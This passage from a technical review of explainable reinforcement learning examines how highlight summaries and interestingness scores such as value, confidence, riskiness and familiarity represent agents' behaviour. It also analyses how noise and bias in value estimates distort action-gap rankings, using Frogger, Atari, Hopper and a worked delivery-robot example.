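Sequeira and Gervasio made eleven types of summary. Six used a single element: maxima, minima, certain states, uncertain states, frequent states or infrequent states. Three were split equally between opposite elements, such as maxima and minima. Each of these nine types had four clips of 21 steps, about five seconds each, selected by a rule that favoured clips from different stages of the game. The tenth type had six clips, one for each element. The last was a single sequence of at most 80 steps from a minimum to a maximum.

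They recruited 82 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 77, excluding those who did badly on a quiz about the rules or rushed through the survey. Each participant saw six of the eleven types, chosen at random, and watched videos of all three agents side by side for each type. Between 36 and 50 people judged each type. The instructions described the agents as "players", with a new set in every round, although the agents were always the same three.

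People rated how much they agreed that each player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help. They also marked the parts of the screen where each player spent more time and where it needed practice.

To see whether viewers understood how the agents compared with one another, the researchers turned the average ratings of the three agents into shares adding up to 1. They did the same for the agents' actual performance, using the mean level reached and the mean number of lives lost. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

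| Summary | Level | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain states | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain states | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

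If one agent has the entire true share, a viewer who saw no difference between the three agents would score 0.46. Scores around 0.5 therefore suggest that people could hardly tell the agents apart, and much higher scores suggest that they put the wrong agent on top. The conversion into shares uses exponentials, which can turn a small difference in ratings into a large difference in shares. A score near 0 means that people got the order about right, especially at the top, but it is only weak evidence that they judged the size of the differences well.

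### Why opposite extremes did better together

People who saw frequent states could tell which agent would reach the highest level but misjudged which one needed help. The optimized agent's common states are on both the road and the river, so it is easy to see that it gets furthest. The high-vision agent's are on the road, and the fear-water agent's are on the road and the grass beyond it. Both therefore look like players who spend their time dealing with cars, and routine footage does not reveal that one of them never crosses the river. The error in the help ratings came mainly from these two agents.

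Infrequent states had the opposite effect. People could tell which agents needed help, but their judgments of skill level were nearly as wrong as possible, mostly because of the optimized and high-vision agents. The high-vision agent's infrequent states are on the river, close to the lilypads, so the clips may have made it look like an expert even though it seldom gets that far.

With two clips of each kind, both scores fell to 0.06. The common states show what an agent normally does and the rare ones show what happens in unusual situations, so each corrects the false impression the other would give alone. Maxima and minima together also did well. Minima alone did badly on both questions, probably because even the best agent's minima include new frogs at the bottom of the screen, which look much the same for every agent. Sequeira and Gervasio say that such clips can make people think all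 the agents fail equally, and the scores of just above 0.5 are consistent with this.

Certainty is an exception, because certain states alone scored 0.09 and 0.02, better on both questions than the mixture of certain and uncertain states. They also had, narrowly, the lowest average in the table. A likely reason is that the agents were consistent in different situations. The optimized agent's certain states show it jumping between logs, and the fear-water agent's show it avoiding cars, so these clips are enough to tell the agents apart. Adding uncertain states fills half the summary with situations in which even the best agent looks hesitant.

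The summary with one clip of each type had the most clips but did poorly. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people and that half the clips showed rare or difficult moments, which made the agents seem worse than they were. Such moments can't be the whole explanation, because they also made up half the clips in the pairs. But the pairs had two clips of each kind, so a viewer could notice a pattern. The six clips in this summary were unlabelled and each was chosen for a different reason, so people couldn't tell which were typical and which were rare accidents. They were also less confident after this summary than after any other.

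Viewers were most confident after watching the single sequence, which also gave them a good idea of the agents' relative abilities. The sequence shows continuous, fairly normal play and ends at the state the agent values most. For the two better agents, that state is on a log facing a lilypad. If the fear-water agent's clip also ended at its highest-valued state, viewers would have seen the agent stop at the edge of the water.

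### Where the agents spent time and needed practice

The results differed somewhat for the questions about parts of the screen. Averaged over the three agents, frequent and infrequent states together gave the most accurate idea of where an agent needed practice, with a divergence of 0.16. For where the agents spent their time, certain and uncertain states together did best at 0.15. The summary with one of each type came second of eleven at 0.17, although Sequeira and Gervasio describe it as giving poor perceptions overall. Six clips of different kinds probably show more of the screen than four of the same kind.

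The practice scores for the fear-water agent are unreliable. The researchers judged where an agent needed practice by how often it died in each part of the screen. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so by this measure it needed no practice there. But the researchers also say that it couldn't get onto the logs, so viewers who correctly answered that it needed practice in the river would have lost marks. None of the eleven summaries scored better than 0.44 for this agent.

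A separate comparison of ratings with absolute performance has a similar flaw. The researchers modelled both as bell curves and measured the distance between them. For the fear-water agent, the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 for every summary, on both level and help. But this agent reached level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so its true performance had no spread. A bell curve with no width can't overlap with people's varied ratings, whatever those ratings are. The method therefore produced the near-maximal distances, and the comparison of relative performance is more informative.

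### How far the results reach

The type of summary had a large effect on people's ratings of the optimized and high-vision agents and a small but significant effect on their ratings of the fear-water agent. Minima and uncertain states produced the most distinctive answers. Sequeira and Gervasio take this as evidence that people should see an agent's difficult moments, but note that these moments are not enough by themselves. Distinctive answers aren't necessarily accurate, and minima had the worst average score of any summary in the table above.

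The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The paper reports no margins of error for the divergences, so it is hard to say whether 0.06 is better than 0.12. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for a "high" or "low" divergence after the fact, to bring out the results they wanted to discuss. A difference as large as 0.00 versus 0.73 probably matters, but the exact order of the better summaries is unreliable.

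Watching three agents side by side makes them easier to rank but also affects their ratings. A mediocre player looks better next to one that never crosses the river, and worse next to one that reaches level 4. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single robot has no such comparison. The three agents were also unusually different by design, and the two weaker ones each had a built-in fault that shows up in a particular part of the screen. Scores based on where an agent goes and how often are well suited to revealing such faults. Two agents that visit the same places and differ only in their timing might look identical in a summary of frequent states.

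The study compared the interestingness elements only with one another, not with random clips, opening clips or highlights chosen by an action gap, so it can't show that any of them helps people more than these simpler methods. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) later extended the approach to agents that use neural networks, but evaluated it by analysing the agents' behaviour, not by showing people new highlights.

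## Uncertainty, surprise and risk in deep reinforcement learning agents

A deep reinforcement learning agent's neural networks give an output for any state, including one the agent has never encountered, and the IxDRL toolkit uses these outputs instead of visit counts. Sequeira and Gervasio run a trained agent many times, record its networks' outputs at each step, and compute up to seven scores from them, each meant to lie between −1 and 1. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier version that had five scores and lacked stochasticity and familiarity.

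Which scores are available depends on what the agent learned in training:

| Dimension | What the agent must have learned | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | State values | Close to its goals | Far from them |
| Goal conduciveness | State values | Prospects improving fast | Prospects worsening fast |
| Incongruity | State values | Better outcome than expected | Worse outcome than expected |
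| Confidence | Action probabilities | Strong preference for a few actions | Nearly even choice |
| Riskiness | Action values or probabilities | Choice of action matters | Actions about equal |
| Stochasticity | A distribution of returns for each action | Outcomes vary | Outcomes predictable |
| Familiarity | Several models that predict the next state | Well-explored situation | Little experience |

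### Value, its slope and its surprises

The value score stretches the state values so that the lowest in all the recorded runs becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. If V₀₁ is the state value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

value(t) = 2V₀₁(sₜ) − 1

The delivery robot's state values range from −30 in the jammed lift to 12 at the fork, so the corridor, with a value of 10, scores 0.90. Without the ten visits to the lift, the lowest value would be 8 and the corridor would score 0. A rare, very low value raises the scores of other states, which makes average value scores hard to compare between agents. Sequeira and Gervasio also want every score to be computable while the agent is acting, but this formula needs the highest and lowest values from all the runs, so a live version would have to take them from earlier runs.

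Goal conduciveness is the slope of the rescaled value, estimated from the three latest steps:

conduciveness(t) = sin(arctan(100 × dV₀₁/dt))

Since sin(arctan x) equals x/√(1 + x²), the result always lies between −1 and 1. With the factor of 100, a rise of 1% of the value range per step scores 0.71. This sensitivity suits a video game in which value changes slightly from frame to frame, but it is far too high for the delivery robot. After two steps in the corridor, moving to the stairwell scores −0.990 and moving into the jammed lift scores −0.99998, although the lift lowers the value twenty times as much.

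Incongruity is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got:

incongruity(t) = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

The toolkit then divides this error by the range of rewards in the task. If the lift jams without warning as the robot comes from the corridor, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the error before dividing is 0.99 × (−30) − 10 = −39.7. Dividing by the reward range doesn't guarantee a score between −1 and 1, because a state value can add up many rewards. The counting framework behind the Frogger study included an early, rough version of this score. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* flags states where the agent's action values are out of proportion to the immediate rewards it expects from the same actions.

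### Confidence and riskiness

Confidence reverses the evenness index J and applies it to the policy's probabilities instead of to counted actions:

confidence(t) = 1 − 2J(π(· | sₜ))

For continuous actions, the toolkit replaces J with another measure of spread. The score depends on how much randomness the training method rewarded, as does the entropy threshold for critical states.

Riskiness is supposed to describe the worst case. For an agent with action values, it is the gap between the best and worst action, as in HIGHLIGHTS. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly and may not learn action values, so for them the toolkit uses

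riskiness(t) = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest action probabilities. The worst action plays no part in this. Here are the scores for the delivery robot with a maximum-entropy policy at temperature 1:

| State | Confidence | Riskiness from probabilities | Best minus worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: narrow bridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 29 |
| D: fork between two routes | 0.94 | 0.98 | 6.5 |
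| B: beside a stairwell | −0.58 | −0.93 | 48 |
| A: open corridor | −0.98 | −0.89 | 0.5 |
| E: jammed lift | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Sequeira and Gervasio expect this version of riskiness to resemble confidence, but suggest that it may help find states where one action is particularly undesirable. The stairwell is such a state, but this measure ranks it below the corridor. Confidence does slightly better because ruling out one of four actions lowers the entropy a little. The probability version of riskiness is closely related to the second-best gap, so an operator who wants to know which actions to forbid would learn more from the smallest action probability.

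### Randomness and inexperience

An agent may be unable to predict what happens next because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has too little experience (epistemic uncertainty). More training reduces only the epistemic kind, so a developer needs to know which one a highlight shows.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separate the two with an ensemble, a group of models trained on different samples of the agent's experience. Each model predicts the whole distribution of returns as a list of quantiles. If θ(τ, ψ) is model ψ's estimate of quantile τ, then

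randomness = variance over τ of [mean over ψ of θ(τ, ψ)]

inexperience = mean over τ of [variance over ψ of θ(τ, ψ)]

Suppose the delivery robot has used an unreliable lift hundreds of times, and the return is 0 or 10 with equal chance. Two models, each with two quantiles, both predict 0 and 10, so randomness is 25 and inexperience is 0. Now suppose the robot has entered a storeroom only once, and nothing in it is random. One model predicts 2 for both quantiles and the other predicts 8 for both, so randomness is 0 and inexperience is 9.

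*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses images of handwritten digits to show how prediction error differs from disagreement between models. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Even after many examples, prediction error stayed high for the 1s, but disagreement fell to almost zero for both digits. This happened because every model had learned to predict the same average image, which for the 1s was always wrong. *URLB* (2021) describes the same weakness in two common novelty scores based on prediction error. It is known as the noisy-TV problem, because an agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching random images on a screen.

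IxDRL's familiarity score uses disagreement between K models that predict the next state:

familiarity(t) = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(ŝᵢ, ŝⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of models, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. Sequeira and Gervasio use the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so two models count as agreeing even if one's predictions are all exactly double the other's. The sum also includes each model's distance from itself, which is 0, so five models in complete disagreement score −0.6 instead of −1.

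Agreement between models doesn't prove that the agent has enough experience either. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that models don't disagree if they start out identical or converge on the same mistake.

Stochasticity needs an agent that learns how likely each of several ordered levels of return is. A dispersion index D is 0 when all the probability is on one level, and 1 when half is on the lowest level and half on the highest. The score averages over the actions:

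stochasticity(t) = (1/|A|) Σ [1 − 4|D(a) − 0.5|]

The printed formula is highest at D = 0.5, for example when the return is spread evenly over all levels. A return that is equally likely to be the best or the worst possible has D = 1 and scores −1, the same as a certain return. If 0 and 10 were the ends of the range, the unreliable lift would get the same score as a perfectly predictable one. Using 2D − 1 instead would fix this.

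### Breakout, Hopper and StarCraft II

Sequeira and Gervasio applied the toolkit to three agents, using 1,000 recorded runs of each. They stopped training before the agents became optimal so that there would be weaknesses to find.

The Breakout agent learned a distribution of returns for each action, which allowed every dimension except familiarity. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and its agent learned an ensemble of models that predict distributions, so all seven dimensions were available. The third agent commanded an army in a custom battle in the strategy game StarCraft II and had neither stochasticity nor familiarity. The toolkit also scores confidence separately for each of Hopper's three joints, and both confidence and riskiness for each of four unit types in StarCraft. This brings the totals to 6 scores for Breakout, 10 for Hopper and 13 for StarCraft. (Hopper's joint forces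 are continuous, and the paper doesn't explain how it calculated riskiness for them.)

Hopper performed best, with a mean reward of 3,415 and a standard deviation of only 105, yet its mean confidence was −0.8. In each hop, confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. The low confidence mostly reflects choices that don't matter, and probably also the training method, Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards randomness. A system that asked for human help whenever confidence was low would ask during every hop.

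Average incongruity was close to zero for all three agents, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute to the lack of randomness in the rewards. But if the state values are accurate, positive and negative errors cancel out even when rewards are random, so the spread of the errors would have been more informative.

For Breakout, they averaged each dimension over a run and grouped runs with similar averages. A run ended when the agent lost a life. A standard measure of cluster quality favoured 14 groups, but they chose five to keep the number and sizes manageable:

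| Runs | Mean lives left | Mean score | Mean steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 | Early in the game, good progress |
| 70 | 1.0 | 359 | 740 | Ball got above the wall and destroyed it from there |
| 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 | Few bricks left, last lives lost |
| 63 | 2.0 | 37 | 166 | Life lost after the ball bounced off the right side |

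The clusters match recognisable stages of the game, which is encouraging because the grouping used no information about score or lives. But the 70 runs in one cluster all had identical scores and lengths, as did the 63 in another. Each of these clusters is probably a single run repeated, which almost any method would group together. The clusters also differed mainly in value and stochasticity, so the other four dimensions seem to have contributed little.

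In StarCraft, the toolkit picked out moments when a score was far outside its usual range, which is the closest it comes to selecting highlights. In one run, the agent's confidence in how to use its Banshees, a type of attack aircraft, dropped suddenly around step 85. The aircraft had turned away from the enemy's main building, and the replay suggested they were going to help the ground troops. A clip of this might be useful to a developer, since the enemy could not shoot the aircraft down and the Banshees could have won the battle alone. Sequeira and Gervasio did no user study, and describe their experiments as a first step towards finding out what people can learn from the scores.

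### Prediction error as a selection score

Showing the moments with the largest TD errors is appealing because that is when events most contradicted the agent's expectations. Research on choosing training data gives some indication of what such a summary would contain. In a simulated walking-robot task, *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) found that states with large positive or negative rewards also had larger TD errors.

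TD error also favours noise. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues tested it on five slot machines with the same average payout but increasing variability. Training that replayed experiences in proportion to TD error kept returning to the noisier machines, even when the estimate of their payout was about right. In a maze with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, it concentrated on the random part. Their alternative score is

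½ log(1 + (δ² + inexperience)/randomness)

where δ is the difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the observed target. Once the prediction is right, δ² is on average about as large as the randomness, so the ratio is near 1 in quiet and noisy states alike. Over 57 Atari games, agents trained with this score had a higher median performance than agents trained with TD error. Nobody seems to have used it to choose clips for people, but it would be easy to try with an agent that already has such an ensemble.

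Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, propose showing TD error to people who are teaching a robot. Such teachers often assume that a robot which keeps failing isn't learning. The proposed signal averages the size of the last N errors, ignoring their sign:

Insight(t) = (1/N) Σ |δₜ₋ᵢ|, for i from 1 to N

Hilpert and colleagues simulated a cleaning robot on an 8-by-8 grid, with rewards for removing dirt and reaching the exit and a penalty for breaking vases. The signal had high peaks in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly increased, so it revealed learning an observer would miss. Later it faded almost everywhere except at the vases, a pattern they compare to trauma.

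With the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, each collision removes about a tenth of the remaining error. After three collisions about 73% is left, and a robot that then avoids vases never corrects the rest. After 50 visits to the exit, less than 1% is left. A large temporal-difference (TD) error can therefore come from noise or from lack of experience, and without its sign, a viewer can't tell whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested the signal on people.

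*Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) builds explanations from a memory that favours states with large TD errors. After training, the agent does a test run, and the explanation lists the memories it relied on most, with the action it took in each. The explanations were given to new agents rather than to people. In two small grid worlds, these agents solved the task in about 250 episodes when the explanation came from a fully trained agent. Explanations from earlier in training also sped up learning but typically led to worse final performance.

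A random selection from the memories used in the test run did nearly as well as the final selection step in the grid worlds, but much worse in a task where a car must build momentum to climb a hill. This comparison supports the final selection step but not TD error itself, because both lists came from the same error-driven memory.

### Showing uncertain and risky moments to people

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024), in *xSRL*, showed people the states with the highest predicted risk. They trained a separate network to estimate the future cost of breaking safety rules:

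Q_risk(s, a) = E[cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + …]

where c is the cost at each step. This differs from IxDRL's riskiness because it measures the harm to expect under the agent's own policy, not the harm a wrong action could do. If the delivery robot never takes the dangerous action beside the stairwell, the predicted risk there is low. The jammed lift would score high if a jam counted as a safety violation, although the action gap there is zero.

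In the study, 270 people answered questions about what an agent steering past obstacles would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents under attack without protection, people who saw only the risky states and their estimated values were right 48% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw a graph of the whole policy. Adding the risk estimates to the graph made no difference. For protected agents, the figures were 69% for risky states, 74% for the graph and 77% for both. The results listed by agent give an average of about 65% for the graph, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. No group saw states chosen at random or by an action gap, so the study can't show whether predicted risk is a good way to choose states.

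In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) wanted to help people decide when to take over from a self-driving car. One of their proposed scores compares an ensemble trained only on the summary with one trained on all the recorded runs. For each test state, it divides the disagreement within the first ensemble by the disagreement within the second. The best summary by this score is the one with the lowest average ratio.

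The score was meant to favour summaries that cover complex situations, but dividing by the disagreement with all the data may work against this. A state where disagreement is 8 with the summary and 4 with all the data contributes 2 to the average, while a state where the values are 0.5 and 0.01 contributes 50. Situations on which the full ensemble agrees can therefore dominate the score.

Their user study, with 160 people, tested a different score, based on how well a model trained on the summary predicts the agent's actions. People who saw a high-scoring summary were better at spotting when to take over (p = 0.02). In an earlier pilot, collisions in a summary swayed people's judgement regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. Any score that favours surprising or dangerous moments could produce summaries with the same effect.

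Uncertain moments can also be dull. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of clips and the agent learns a reward function from their choices. Systems often choose the clips by model disagreement or entropy. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *SENIOR* that this can produce clips in which a robot hardly moves, leaving people with nothing to judge. Their method prefers pairs in which the robot arm moves a lot and in different directions. Combined with a new exploration method, it averaged 86% or 97% success on six simulated tasks, depending on the underlying algorithm, while the best of five existing methods averaged 70%. But the comparisons were made by a program that knew the true reward. Such a program can easily rank two nearly motionless clips, so the results don't show whether people find the chosen clips easier to compare.

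## Errors in the value estimates

When an agent has only estimates of its action values, a single bad one can produce a large gap in a state where the choice of action makes no difference. It helps to split each estimate into three parts:

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b(s) + e(s, a)

Here b(s) is the error shared by all actions in a state, and e(s, a) is the error specific to one action. The shared error cancels in every gap, in the variance and in the entropy of a policy computed from the values. If the robot overrates all four actions beside the stairwell by 100, the gap there is still 48. The shared error can distort scores that use the level of the state value, such as value extremes and temporal-difference errors.

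### Gaps that come from noise

Suppose all n actions in a state are equally good, and their specific errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The measured best-minus-worst gap is then the largest error minus the smallest. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the smallest error lies as far below zero, on average, as the largest lies above it. The expected gap is therefore

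E[gap] = 2s × n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The part after 2s is the expected maximum of n such variables. It is 1.03 for four actions and 1.82 for 18, the size of the full Atari action set, so the expected gaps are 2.06s and 3.64s.

With s = 5, the jammed lift has a true gap of 0 but an expected measured gap of 10.3, which is larger than the fork's true gap of 6.5. The same noise raises the fork's expected gap to about 12.2, so the fork still ranks higher on average, but if the robot measures each state once, the lift ranks higher about 40% of the time. The gaps for the stairwell and the bridge remain much larger, at about 52 and 33.

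The exact constants depend on the errors being normal and independent, but the effect does not. Any set of numbers with standard deviation σ has a range of at least 2σ. When the true values are equal, the measured gap is therefore at least twice the standard deviation of the errors in that state.

The scores differ in how much they suffer. This table again uses s = 5:

| Score | Fork, without errors | Four equal actions, with errors | Eighteen equal actions, with errors |
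|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 6.5 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| Best minus average | 4.65 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Best minus second-best | 6 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Variance | 7.2 | 18.8 | 23.6 |

The second-best gap is the most robust to these errors, and extra actions make it more so because the two highest estimates then lie closer together. But it underrates demanding states. On the bridge, the highest estimate among the three bad actions is about 4 too high, so the expected gap falls from 29 to about 25. Best-minus-average stays at 21.75 there because one action is far ahead and the errors average out.

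The effect of errors on entropy depends on their size relative to the temperature. Suppose the errors on the lift's four actions are 4, 0, −1 and −3. At temperature 1, the entropy of the resulting policy is 0.14 instead of the 1.39 it would be without errors, so the lift counts as critical under a threshold of 0.5. At temperature 20, the entropy is still 1.38. A separately trained policy network may smooth out some of these errors, because it learns from many successive versions of the values.

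### The luckiest visits

Errors have a larger effect on a summary because it shows only the few highest-scoring visits out of thousands. Suppose each visit to the corridor is a slightly different state with its own errors, again with s = 5. The average measured gap is about 10, but the largest of 600 is typically about 26. The largest of the fork's 100 measured gaps is also about 26. If a rule allows only one clip of each place, the third clip, after the stairwell and the bridge, is about equally likely to show the corridor or the fork. The corridor's largest gap matches the fork's only because the robot visits the corridor so often.

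This is a form of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. Neural networks probably reduce the effect, since neighbouring states tend to have similar errors and 600 visits then amount to far fewer independent draws. But this similarity also means that an error can affect a whole region of states, making every clip from that region look important.

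Karino and colleagues used critical states to guide training. They point out that acting greedily in a state wrongly detected as critical isn't critical for success. In a five-clip summary, however, a false detection takes up a fifth of the viewer's time.

### Actions the agent has hardly tried

The errors are rarely the same size for every action. Suppose the return from a single try in the corridor has a standard deviation of 20, and the robot has taken its favourite action 597 times and each of the other three once. The average for the favourite is then accurate to within about 0.8, but the lowest of the three single tries is about 17 below the true values on average. The corridor's measured gap is therefore around 17 or more instead of 0.5.

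Further experience corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If a single try went unusually well, the robot will prefer that action and take it again, which corrects the estimate. If the try went badly, the robot will avoid the action and the low estimate will remain. Such underestimates affect best-minus-worst the most, because it always uses the lowest estimate. Best-minus-average divides the error by the number of actions, and the second-best gap ignores a neglected action unless its estimate is one of the two highest.

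### Overestimation in Q-learning

Researchers first studied these errors because they harm training. If the estimates are noisy, the maximum in the Q-learning update is too high on average, and the update passes the excess back to earlier states. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that errors from any source can cause this overestimation. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates average zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

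This overestimate varies, so it does not cancel in a highlight score as a uniform one would. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, note that the bias is strongest where the action values are close together. Suppose the three safe actions beside the stairwell lead to the corridor, where the values nearly tie, and the fourth leads to a fall that ends the run. With s = 5, a single update overestimates the values of the safe actions by about 5 but does not overestimate the value of the fall, so the stairwell's gap grows from 48 to about 53.

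Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In the six Atari games they plotted, its value estimates ended up consistently higher than the returns it achieved. In the two most extreme cases, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. This brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns.

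Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two value functions, each of which evaluates the other's choices, reduced the overestimation in 42 games. Two completely separate networks often underestimated instead. Critics (networks that estimate values) for continuous control can also underestimate. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they undervalued a simulated running robot's returns because their training targets used the lower of two estimates.

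These measurements provide little information about the gaps between action values. Nagarajan and colleagues averaged the difference between predicted and achieved returns over only the actions that the agents took. The average could be large because the estimates for all actions were off by the same amount, which would leave the gaps unchanged. It could also be small even if the estimates for the actions that the agents avoided were badly wrong.

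Changing the training target wouldn't stop noise from inflating highlight scores either. SARSA's target averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum, as Q-learning's does. In a simulation in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), added noise made Q-learning's values too high but hardly affected SARSA's. However, a highlight score takes the maximum and minimum of the value estimates after training, so noise in SARSA's final estimates would still inflate it.

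### Small action gaps

In real games, the gaps between action values can be tiny compared with the values themselves. The 2015 paper *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, the average gap between the best and second-best action was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. With a gap that small, an error in one action's estimate equal to 0.3% of the state value is enough to reverse the order of the two actions.

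The action an agent values most in a given state often changes during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared Atari agents before and after a single learning update and found that the highest-valued action changed in about 10% of states. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, the figure was still about 5%. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that a 10% change would take 1,000 learning updates. Changes were less common where action gaps were larger, and most were not between equivalent actions.

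This problem is less serious for the agent's own performance. As *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains, an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, but the mistake then loses little return. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) cites results that use this fact to derive a tighter bound on the policy's losses from a bound on value errors. Highlights don't benefit in the same way, because confusing two actions in the corridor can leave a clip out of the summary even though it lowers the robot's return by at most 0.5.

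The ranking has a similar but weaker guarantee. If no action value is wrong by more than ε, a best-minus-worst gap is wrong by at most 2ε, and two states whose true gaps differ by more than 4ε keep their order. The gaps for the stairwell and the bridge differ by 19, so these states keep their order as long as every action-value error is below 4.75. The fork and the corridor keep theirs as long as every error is below 1.5.

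Errors that small may be hardest to achieve where the gaps are smallest. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that learning suffers when gap sizes differ greatly between states. It suggests that training on squared error may produce errors of similar size in every state, so an error that is acceptable for a gap of 48 would be too large for a gap of 0.5.

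Some researchers responded by making the gaps larger. Bellemare and colleagues describe an agent that can eat cake for a reward of 1, at a 50% risk of moving to a permanently bad state. Under the ordinary definition, the value of abstaining is higher than that of eating by a small amount, ε. Their "consistent" rule assumes that an agent that stays in the same state will repeat the same action. This increases the gap to ε/(1 − γ/2), which is almost twice as large with γ = 0.99. A second rule, advantage learning, lowers each action's value by a fraction α of its distance from the best. After exact convergence, every gap is 1/(1 − α) times its original size, or ten times with α = 0.9. Agents trained with advantage learning did significantly better than DQN in 37 of 60 Atari games and worse in one.

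Gaps from agents trained with different rules therefore aren't comparable when selecting highlights. Advantage learning stretches all gaps equally, so the ranking within one agent doesn't change. The consistent rule widens a gap only where an action can leave the agent in the same state, so it would favour clips where the agent can get stuck.

### Recent tests of learned critics

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on differences between actions. Eight simulated firefighting agents each choose among 20 actions at every step, and a critic estimates the whole team's return for each action an agent could take. An action's "credit" is its estimated value minus the average value under the agent's policy, so it is closely related to the best-minus-average gap. Moghaddasi checked the credit by restoring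 a saved state, forcing each of the 20 actions in turn, and playing every version to the end 16 times, with the same random events for all 20 actions.

Four critics predicted the team's return well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variance. But their estimates of the credit due to individual actions were 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large in a check at earlier moments that used 64 replays per action. Moghaddasi also proves that fitting a critic to the returns of the actions taken does not determine the values of the other actions without further constraints on the critic.

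In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases tested for each critic, all 20 actions led to exactly the same return in every replay, yet the critic gave them different values. The credit was therefore not simply too large by one constant factor, which would have left a highlight ranking unchanged. Some of these cases could end up in a summary even though the choice of action made no difference. The results may overstate the problem for a single agent, because one firefighter among eight often has little effect on the team's return, so the true differences are unusually small.

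Large gaps between value estimates are somewhat more reliable than small ones. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic compared pairs of actions proposed by the agent's own policy and ordered 57% of them correctly. Accuracy was 53% for the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% for the quarter with the largest. Choosing actions with this critic still raised the agent's success rate from 56.9% to 70.4%, so a critic can evidently be useful for acting even when it gets almost three in ten of its clearest comparisons wrong.

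Identifying the best state in a set is harder than ordering two states. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared a language model's critic with the average of 256 sampled continuations from each state. At the last position tested, the critic ordered 78% of pairs correctly but scored 15% at finding the best state, on a scale corrected for chance. A critic with access to privileged information scored 94% and 50% on the same two measures. The test ranked states by value rather than by gap, but it is relevant to highlight summaries because they also depend on the top of a ranking.

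### Wrong rewards and weak agents

A summary can also mislead when the values are accurate for a reward that leaves out something people care about. Suppose the delivery robot's designers forgot to penalise falls, and a fall down the stairs only delays the parcel. The fourth action might then be worth 5 instead of −40. The stairwell's gap would be 3, so the stairwell would rank below the fork. More training would only make these estimates more certain. The Frogger agent that lost 10,000 points for drowning had the opposite problem, a penalty so large that it dominated everything else.

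An agent may also be too weak to recognise a dangerous state. People reliably preferred highlights only for the strongest Pac-Man player, and Amir and Amir suggest one possible reason is that the less trained agents' values were less accurate, so those agents picked worse moments. They didn't test this explanation. One test would be to select clips from the weak agents' games using the strong agent's values.

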